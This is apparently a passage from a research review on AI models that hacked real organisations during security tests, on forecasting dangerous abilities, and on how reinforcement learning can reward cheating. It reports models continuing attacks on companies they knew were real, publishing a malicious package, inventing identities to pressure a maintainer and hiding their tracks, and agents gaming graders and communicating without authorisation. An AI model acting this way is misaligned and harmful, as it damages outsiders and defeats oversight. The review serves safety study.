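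This is important evidence because nobody had asked the model to attack anything. Similarly, Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour only during monitored internal use. But OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions it monitored or how many went wrong, so the case shows that a model can overstep in ordinary research work, but not how often this happens.

### Anthropic's search through its own tests

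After OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests for similar incidents on 23 July and stopped all such tests that day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic had identified all three by 24 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

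An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The models therefore did not have to escape from anything, as a correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* states.

The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It attacked that company in four runs, got into a database with several hundred rows of real data, and deleted some records. In all four runs, it noted in its written reasoning that the company was real but continued the attack.

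Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if it was connected to the real internet, but it then convinced itself that its environment was simulated.

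The third model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

In July, Anthropic regarded all this as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models, and was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped. It now thinks the models were reckless and showed biased reasoning, reading the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When they restarted the internal research model, it continued its attack on most attempts, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck. Opus 4.7, however, was much less likely to go ahead when researchers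 added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave on a real network.

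The first search had also missed a set of runs, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for an independent inquiry by METR. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to read the 9.2 million that showed some sign of internet access. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This result is fairly good evidence that such attacks are rare at Anthropic, although a Claude model did most of the reading.

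### One faulty test environment, several companies

Irregular also tests models for other companies. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had attacked a real website during an Irregular test, again because the site's address matched the name of a fictional target. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service after an Irregular error left the model connected to the internet. Meta also confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). The Information, a technology publication, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1, which had been public since July according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026). These reports do not show whether the test took place before or after its release.

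Google was the last to disclose an incident. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, describes it as one of the only AI companies that had not yet disclosed a security lapse. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that in May the Gemini model got into the protected systems of three companies, which it mistook for authorised targets. Google said that the model stopped once it determined that the companies were real, that no damage resulted, and that it did not consider the behaviour misalignment. In July, Anthropic took a similar view of its own incidents, but abandoned it after rerunning them. Google's conclusion would be more convincing if the company published a comparable analysis.

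The same testing company was responsible for all of these cases, so they should not count as separate evidence that tests are badly run. They do suggest that the behaviour is not specific to one developer's training, because models from four companies attacked real systems when they had internet access they should not have had.

### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

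The rate for Mythos 5 is far higher than anything in Anthropic's review, where seven runs out of more than 141,000 led to the four incidents. The comparison is rough because Anthropic counted every run in which it thought a model could have got online, whereas AISI deliberately gave its agents an internet connection and a hard task.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, and later agents found and used what it had left.

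AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut down every run within an hour. The institute found no real-world harm, but it said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert, not because technical barriers prevented it.

AISI's findings also show that impossible tasks explain only some of the overstepping. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going outside the rules. In other runs, the agent overstepped even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

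The table shows how long it took for the incidents with known dates to come to light. All dates are from 2026.

| Incident | Models | When it happened | When it came to light | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI research model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 11–13 July | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July; OpenAI saw its own part on 20 July | Blocked, but agents got through |
| Anthropic, first three | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, internal research model | From April | 24 July | Open by mistake |
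| Anthropic, fourth | Early version of Opus 4.6 | January | August | Open by mistake |
| AISI | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–28 July | 28 July | Open on purpose |
| Google | Gemini | May | Google confirmed it on 18 September | Open by mistake |

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers four AI companies in February and March 2026, uses the headings of means, motive and opportunity. These headings are also useful for organizing the evidence from the incidents that came to light afterwards.

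The Hugging Face agents found previously unknown flaws and used them to break into a technology company's working systems. Most of the other attacks needed much less skill. Anthropic says that in the three incidents it first reported, Claude used only basic techniques against weakly protected targets. So even a model that is not the most capable can harm an outsider if it can reach one with poor security.

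The models' motives were narrower than many people had feared. Nothing published so far shows a model with a lasting aim of its own, like the schemers that worry Stix and colleagues. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to avoid oversight. The agents at OpenAI did cooperate, and one at AISI deceived real people, but they too were trying to finish a task or get a good score. The narrower motive makes little difference to a company whose servers they broke into, but it does make the behaviour easier to anticipate, because the risk is greatest when a persistent model has a task that it cannot complete in the permitted way.

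These cases differ most from everyday AI use in the opportunity the models had. Testers had switched off safeguards, asked the models to hack and, in some cases, left a connection open by mistake. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models attack systems outside their task. OpenAI found that the rate of such attacks can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with the standing instructions and software used in its public products. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the transcripts OpenAI tested it on.

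The results are preliminary, and the company chose the test itself. Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough when tens of thousands of agents are running. Very roughly, it would have cut 700 attackers to seven, or possibly to none, since the agents recruited one another.

Still, the finding is a good reason not to assume that customers face the same danger as Hugging Face did. It also weakens the case for waiting until release to add safeguards. OpenAI already had measures that made this behaviour much rarer, but it used them for its products and not for the test. A model can therefore be more dangerous to outsiders during testing than after release.

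Two of the models were already available when AISI tested them: GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, and a small group of organisations could use Mythos 5. The strongest evidence comes from OpenAI's research model, which was behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, and from the incidents in Anthropic's regular pre-release tests. These cases show that a model can harm outsiders before any customer has used it. The harm so far has been limited to stolen data and credentials, some deleted records and a good deal of work for the victims. The record does not show how often unreleased models misbehave, because outsiders know only what developers and testers have found and chosen to disclose, and Anthropic's first search of its own files missed an incident.

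### Testing as a hazard

Almost all of these attacks happened because someone was checking whether a model was dangerous. Several features of hacking tests make such attacks more likely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that these tests favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. The tests also need a model without its usual safeguards, and another organisation often runs them on its own machines, where the developer may not be watching. Anthropic had built up monitoring of its staff's coding agents by the summer, but it admits that it had neglected to monitor tests, especially those run by outside companies. It reviewed only a sample of the transcripts from many of its tests, after the runs had finished.

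AISI says it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. A weaker model with the same connection would probably have given up or failed. A test environment that was safe for one generation of models can become unsafe for the next, even if nobody changes it.

This complicates the simplest proposal for early safety work, which is to test a finished model before the public can use it. The test is itself risky, so some protection has to be in place before it starts. Running the same test earlier in training would create the same risk earlier. But skipping such tests would be worse, because a developer that never measured a model's hacking ability would have to guess which safeguards it needed.

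Testers disagree about how far they should isolate a model. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that some security experts think cutting models off from the internet could hide what they can do. Dan Lahav, who runs Irregular, argues that a test has to come as close as possible to the real threat, and that certain models may need controlled access to realistic online environments. He has a point, because real attackers have internet access. But his company's mistakes put several of these models online, and the British incident shows the risk of deliberately granting access without watching closely enough.

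However, several of the faults had nothing to do with realism, such as an impossible task, a fictional company with a real company's name, and instructions that wrongly told the model it was offline. Testers can correct these mistakes without making the tests any less informative about a model's abilities.

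## When in training do dangerous abilities appear, and can they be forecast?

A developer can have safeguards ready in time only if it knows roughly when a model will need them. Abilities grow at every stage of development and can keep growing after training ends, so a model rarely becomes dangerous at a single moment. Forecasts of overall progress have been fairly good, but testers have been much worse at predicting when a model will be able to do a particular dangerous task.

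### Where abilities come from

Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge. To predict the next line of a biology textbook or a computer program, a model has to learn some biology or programming. A base model may therefore contain a good deal of information about viruses or software flaws before anyone has trained it to answer questions. It uses this knowledge clumsily, because it continues text instead of following instructions, but testers, or anyone who steals the model, can draw much of it out with a few examples or a little extra training.

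Reinforcement learning (RL) mainly teaches a model to use its knowledge over many actions, such as trying something, reading the error message and trying again. Breaking into a network depends heavily on this skill, but answering a question about a pathogen does not. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. These fields suit RL because computers can check answers automatically. Progress is slower where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

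Hacking is probably one of the skills that improve faster, because a program can check whether an attack worked, whereas checking the design of a new pathogen takes a laboratory. This suggests that a developer should expect the two dangers to grow at different speeds and forecast them separately.

Tools and extra thinking time make a model more capable without changing its weights. A model that can run code can check its own work, and a model with more time can try several approaches and keep the best. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found that extra thinking time could let a small model beat one 14 times its size on problems the small model could already sometimes solve.

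### What a checkpoint test can miss

A test of one checkpoint gives a lower bound on what that model and its successors can do. A model that fails may still have the ability, because the testers may not have given it the right prompts, the right tools or enough time. A later version may also gain an ability that the tested model lacked.

A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining is especially likely to look weak. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights as a run nears its end, which noticeably improves the model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues noted in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that a checkpoint from partway through a long run predicts text less well than a model whose run was planned to end at that point.

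A model's abilities can improve greatly after pretraining, at little expense. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compared techniques such as better prompts, tools and extra training on chosen examples. Most improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used) would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Any further training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original run. A developer that tested only a base model would miss these gains. A model that recognises a test and holds back would also score too low.

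Safety decisions require an upper bound on a model's abilities, and testers can get closer to one by choosing easier tasks. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template that companies can adapt, recommends tasks that a model would have to master before it could do something dangerous. If the model fails them even after testers have given it good tools and trained it to attempt harmful tasks, it very likely lacks the dangerous ability. This conclusion holds only for the version tested and the techniques known at the time, so the template also requires a safety margin and repeated tests.

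### Scaling laws and "emergent" abilities

Researchers learned to forecast pretraining before they could forecast anything else about a model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Loss fell smoothly as models, data and compute grew. When the other factors kept pace, it followed a simple formula:

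L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. Some of these trends held over more than a ten-millionfold range. Developers can use such formulas, called scaling laws, to predict a large model's loss from experiments on small models, which take less compute.

In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI says it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. But it found some abilities hard to predict. On one reasoning task, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

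Loss is a poor guide to specific dangers, because nobody knows in advance at what loss a model will become able to break into a bank's computers. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) made this problem famous in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of their examples, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply.

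Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. An arithmetic test that gives credit only when every digit is right hides the progress of a model that gets more and more digits right. With partial credit, the same models improved smoothly. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had reported on a large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

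For example, suppose a model must get all 50 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^50.

| Reliability per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

A gradual rise in reliability per step from 95% to 99% can turn a model that nearly always fails a long task into one that usually succeeds. Measuring only finished tasks can therefore make steady progress look sudden. The exact figures would differ for real agents, which can notice and correct some mistakes, but a small gain per step can still have a large effect on a long task.

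Schaeffer and colleagues were right about many of the curves, but their argument is less reassuring for safety than it may sound. An attack on a power station does no damage if the last step fails, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters to the victim. Their finding is more useful as advice to testers, who can get earlier warning by recording how far a model gets and how reliably it performs each step. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) took a similar approach in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, which compared about 100 public models. They found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves, which they could predict from weaker models. METR cites this as an example of the forecasting it wants developers to do before training.

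### METR's time-horizon trend

Forecasters now often measure progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is the human working time of the tasks that it completes half the time. The calculation fits a curve of roughly this form:

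P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A model with a five-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours.

Time horizons are now doubling faster. In January, METR (2026) reported that its original results showed them doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Unreleased models may have even longer horizons, so a developer that plans around the published trend could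 already be underestimating its own models.

The growth rate of time horizons is better established than any model's exact horizon. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for errors in the human times and for people who failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too high or too low.

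A doubling of the time horizon may not always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This suggests that some of the early growth was easier than it looked, but it is not a reason to dismiss the later growth.

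Critics also doubt that the measure describes real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. This is a serious objection to the expectation that a model with a 27-hour horizon can replace three days of an employee's work. It matters less for hacking, where the task is often well defined and a computer can check the result.

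### How good have the forecasts been?

Forecasters have missed in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls thinking there were fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps to an eight-hour time horizon by August, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning (RL). Companies did expand RL, but no very large jumps followed. Greenblatt put the horizon's doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024.

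A cautious forecast made in January soon looked too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that she had predicted the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, up from about 5 for its predecessor. Cotra then guessed that models would pass 100 hours by December, if horizons that long could still be measured.

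METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to Cotra's first forecast than to the revised one. The comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, one surprising model is not a good reason to abandon a long-term trend.

A trend may also change because AI speeds up AI research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's benchmark progress, but that METR had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping competitors. If progress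 keeps accelerating, forecasts that extrapolate from past trends will be too low.

### How often should a developer test?

A model can change more when tests are further apart. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months.

| Time between tests | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Growth if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
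| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |

At the old pace, the horizon grew about 1.8-fold in six months. At the current pace, it grows that much in three months and about 3.2-fold in six. A developer that chose a six-month testing schedule in 2024 would have to test about twice as often today to keep the same margin.

The table shows steady improvement by the best public models on software tasks. A single training run can produce a much larger change in a few weeks, and other abilities may improve faster or slower. Scheduled tests are therefore best treated as a minimum, with additional tests whenever a model has had much more training or gets new tools.

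### Two models that beat expectations

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had described as a leap in hacking, was a test of how well trends predict a dangerous ability. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, written for Epoch AI, Ho (2026) checked that description against the public evidence. Ho concluded in June that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

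A seven-month error is large in AI development. It is longer than the gap between tests under a six-month rule, and about twice the fifteen weeks for which Anthropic kept that level of ability out of general use. A developer that had timed its safeguards by the trend would have had them ready more than half a year late, though the trend would still have given it reason to expect this ability fairly soon.

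AISI had a bigger surprise. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete its simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), the institute then built harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

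OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, a UK cybersecurity test. GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 12, with an unrelated technical fault stopping the other run (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, at a median cost of $168 (Geo News, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

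The scoring may explain some of the jump from failing every run to completing every run. In the 50-step example, a model that reduced its mistakes from 5% of steps to 0.5% would go from succeeding 8% of the time to 78%. With an 8% success rate, it could easily fail a dozen runs in a row, and with a 78% success rate, it would have about a one in 20 chance of completing all of them. But making a tenth as many mistakes is a large improvement, so the models probably did get much better at hacking between generations.

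The test was also easier than a real attack in some respects. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. These conditions make the result weaker evidence about attacks on real companies, but they don't explain why Sol failed and both Astra models succeeded. AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for hacking. Since that rating calls for safeguards during development, OpenAI would have needed to predict the rating before it finished the models.

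### Rules that tie tests to training

Anthropic's first safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), required the company to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in a model's "effective compute", even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months. Effective compute is the amount of computation adjusted for better methods, so a new technique that gets the same result with half the compute counts as a doubling. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of further training.

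In October 2024, Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six, partly because such frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests. It kept the fourfold rule. Since February 2026, its policy has relied mainly on risk reports, which it must publish every three to six months, though it still tests new models. This approach lets Anthropic consider everything it knows about a model, including how staff use it, but the earlier rules made it easier for employees and outsiders to tell when a test was overdue, which was an advantage when a company was in a hurry.

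METR's template still requires a full round of tests for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested, and another round at least every six months. Before training a more capable model, the developer must also write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the next step will not take the model past a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards. An outside organisation must approve it. If the developer cannot confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security matches the model's abilities, it must stop frontier development until it can.

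METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of twelve published company policies said when or how often to test, and eight set conditions for halting development. A rule that ties testing to increases in compute is easy to apply to pretraining, but it can miss later gains. Davidson and colleagues found that many techniques improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. If better tools do the same, a model can gain more ability than a fourfold step in compute would give it, with hardly any additional training. A developer therefore has to count such gains as effective compute, or test again whenever it makes them.

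### What a forecast can decide before a run starts

Before training begins, a developer can use scaling laws to estimate the model's loss quite accurately and its general abilities roughly. It can also extend trends in models' hacking or software skills to get a range for when a dangerous ability might appear. These estimates are enough to decide how secure the computers must be, which tests to prepare, which checkpoints to run them on, and what result would stop training. Since Mythos Preview came seven months early, it would be sensible to prepare for a model at least that far ahead of the central forecast.

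A forecast cannot show that a particular model will lack a particular ability. AISI misjudged how long it would take a model to breach its hardest network, even though it was testing the best available models itself. Scaling laws for ability also cannot predict whether a model will learn to misbehave. A developer therefore needs to test the actual model even when the forecast is reassuring.

An alarming forecast is a stronger reason to prepare for danger than to cancel a training run. The developer can start training and pause at a checkpoint if tests confirm the danger. If the forecast is wrong, the developer has done some unnecessary preparation but has not given up a whole model. Pausing does not prevent theft, however, so if the likely range of abilities includes one that would make the model too dangerous to hold under current security, the developer should improve its security before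 starting the run.

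## Can training teach a model to misbehave?

Forecasts of what a model will be able to do don't establish what it will tend to do. Reinforcement learning (RL) affects both. It makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, and cheating sometimes scores well, so a model can learn to cheat without the developer intending or even noticing it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, who study whether rewarding good conduct carries over to new situations, write that RL can introduce unexpected misalignment through reward hacking and deception.

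People disagree about how broadly training can teach a model to misbehave. The model may learn a few separate tricks, which disappear once the developer fixes the tasks that rewarded them, or it may learn a general habit of working out what earns a high score and doing that, even when its developers want something else.

### How a cheat gets stronger

In a common form of RL, the model attempts the same task several times and a program scores each attempt. Subtracting the group's average score from an attempt's score gives that attempt's advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from the attempt.

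Suppose a model attempts a programming task eight times. The task is so hard that seven honest attempts fail and score 0. In the other, the model writes the expected answers directly into the program, which passes the tests and scores 1. The average score is 0.125.

| Attempt | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The cheat | 1 | 1 − 0.125 = +0.875 |
| Each of the seven honest failures | 0 | 0 − 0.125 = −0.125 |

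Training adjusts the model's weights to make the steps of the cheating attempt more likely, including the reasoning that led up to the cheating. The honest attempts become slightly less likely. If the model had ended one of them by reporting that it could not do the task, that report would also get −0.125, so the same update that reinforced cheating would make the model less likely to admit failure.

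If a group of eight attempts contains no cheat, all eight score 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the task. If the model cheats with probability p on each attempt, the chance that a group contains at least one cheat is 1 − (1 − p)^8.

| How often the model cheats | Groups of eight with at least one cheat |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 12.5% | 66% |
| 50% | 99.6% |

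As cheating becomes more common, it is rewarded in more groups, so it grows faster. Its growth slows only when most attempts already involve cheating and the average score is close to 1. A low starting rate gives a developer little protection in a large run. With 100,000 such groups, a cheat that occurs once in a thousand attempts would turn up in about 800 of them.

Biologists use the replicator equation to model competing variants in a population, where a variant spreads if it does better than average. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation of this form for RL on language models. It implies that training can push a model away from a correct approach if that approach is less general than competing approaches and so scores below average.

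RL can only strengthen something the model does at least occasionally. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) describe it as amplifying behaviours that the model learned in pretraining. RL strengthens honest success as well as cheating. If three honest attempts and one cheat score 1 while four other attempts score 0, the average is 0.5 and each of the four successes gets +0.5, because the scorer gives honest and dishonest successes the same score. On tasks that the model cannot do honestly, only cheating can be rewarded, so impossible tasks are particularly bad to leave in a training run.

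### Traits that spread without a reward

A trait can spread even if the score does not depend on it, because it occurs more often in attempts that score well. In the example, suppose the model ignored a warning message in the cheating attempt and in one of the honest failures. The advantages of those two attempts add up to 0.875 − 0.125 = +0.75, so training makes ignoring warnings more common. If the model had ignored the warning in all eight attempts, the total would be zero and the trait would not spread.

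*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes this precise with the Price equation, another borrowing from evolutionary biology. For a small training step, it says roughly that:

change in a trait's average level ∝ covariance of the trait with reward

The paper first tests the equation in a simulation small enough to calculate exactly. Reward depends on a hidden quality of each action, and the trait is correlated with that quality but does not affect the reward. Only the trait's starting level and its correlation with quality vary. The trait's level rises when the correlation is positive and falls when it is negative. The paper then tests the equation on small language models, so the equation's fit to the largest training runs is less certain.

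Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a larger project by van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, extends the idea. It introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which splits the change in a trait's frequency into the separate training pressures that cause it. A developer could then identify and remove the pressure behind a bad trait, instead of arguing about the cause from general principles. The team checked the framework on several RL set-ups and models.

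The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. A trick for spreadsheets earns a reward only in spreadsheet tasks, whereas working out what the scorer checks can earn one in almost any task. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model, in which enough variety in the training tasks can make reasoning about reward dominate even if it starts out very rare. This is awkward for developers, because variety also makes a model more generally useful. But a toy model shows only what follows from its assumptions, so developers still have to measure which traits go with high scores in a real run.

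Repetition alone seems to have much less effect. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, 2026) gave a model a persona or belief, then trained a series of models, each on its predecessor's output. When they trained the models simply to imitate that output, the traits mostly faded or stayed constant. This suggests that a bad trait grows only if something selects for it, and that developers should look first at which behaviour their scoring rewards.

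### OpenAI's training records

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI used AI monitors to search millions of training and testing records for misbehaviour in the agents' written reasoning, actions and final answers. In the training runs that produced the internal research model that led the attack, several kinds of misbehaviour became more common as training went on.

Cheating increased over the runs that contributed to the model. Most of it was simple, such as finding an answer on a public website or in an old version of some code. Some was much more elaborate. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original anyway, copied it into its submission and received a high score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the agent's written reasoning, in which it asked whether this was allowed and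 decided it was fine.

Agents also increasingly probed parts of their environment unrelated to the task, such as hidden files or the code that scored them. One training task required an agent to publish a post with a particular update time, but the interface had no field for it. The agent took administrator control of its machine and changed the time there, and training rewarded this. A person with the same instructions would probably have said that the field was missing, but, as in the worked example, the scoring gave the agent no reason to do so.

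The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to another agent, rose sharply, so tracking only the total would have missed the change. OpenAI thinks the behaviour arose because agents were legitimately trained to cooperate through an approved tool, and some agents without the tool then found other ways to cooperate.

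These trends are weaker evidence than a planned experiment. OpenAI's chart of probing covers part of one training run, and its charts of communication cover one run. OpenAI made the charts after the incident, using monitors it had adjusted to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in it. Adjusting a monitor could raise the count throughout a run, but it does not easily explain a rise from beginning to end, unless later versions of the model also wrote more openly about their actions. A bigger problem is that OpenAI examined these runs because the resulting model had attacked another company. Runs that produced well-behaved models might show the same trends or none.

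Outsiders have not confirmed the trends either. The inquiry METR (2026) published focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, after this training, and Redwood Research notes that checking the claims in OpenAI's report was outside its scope. OpenAI says only that reinforcement of this behaviour "may have contributed" to what the model did in its hacking tests.

The training overlapped with the period in May and June when agents had an unplanned message board and internet access. OpenAI says the agents that rebuilt the board in July ran on a model trained during that period. A security gap in a training environment is therefore more dangerous than the same gap in a single test, because the model can earn rewards for using it and then look for similar gaps elsewhere.

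### Models that side with the grader

OpenAI's records show how a model behaves but not why. A model might write good code because users need it or because a grader (the automated process that scores it) rewards it, and the code would be the same in both cases. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two cases apart. It defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

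The researchers give two copies of a model opposite beliefs by training each on thousands of fictional documents, such as blog posts and internal memos. One copy learns that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and the other copy learns the reverse. The documents describe only what people or graders prefer, not how AI models behave, so the copies can't just imitate behavior they have read about. If each copy then writes code in the style it learned the grader prefers, the researchers have evidence of reward-seeking.

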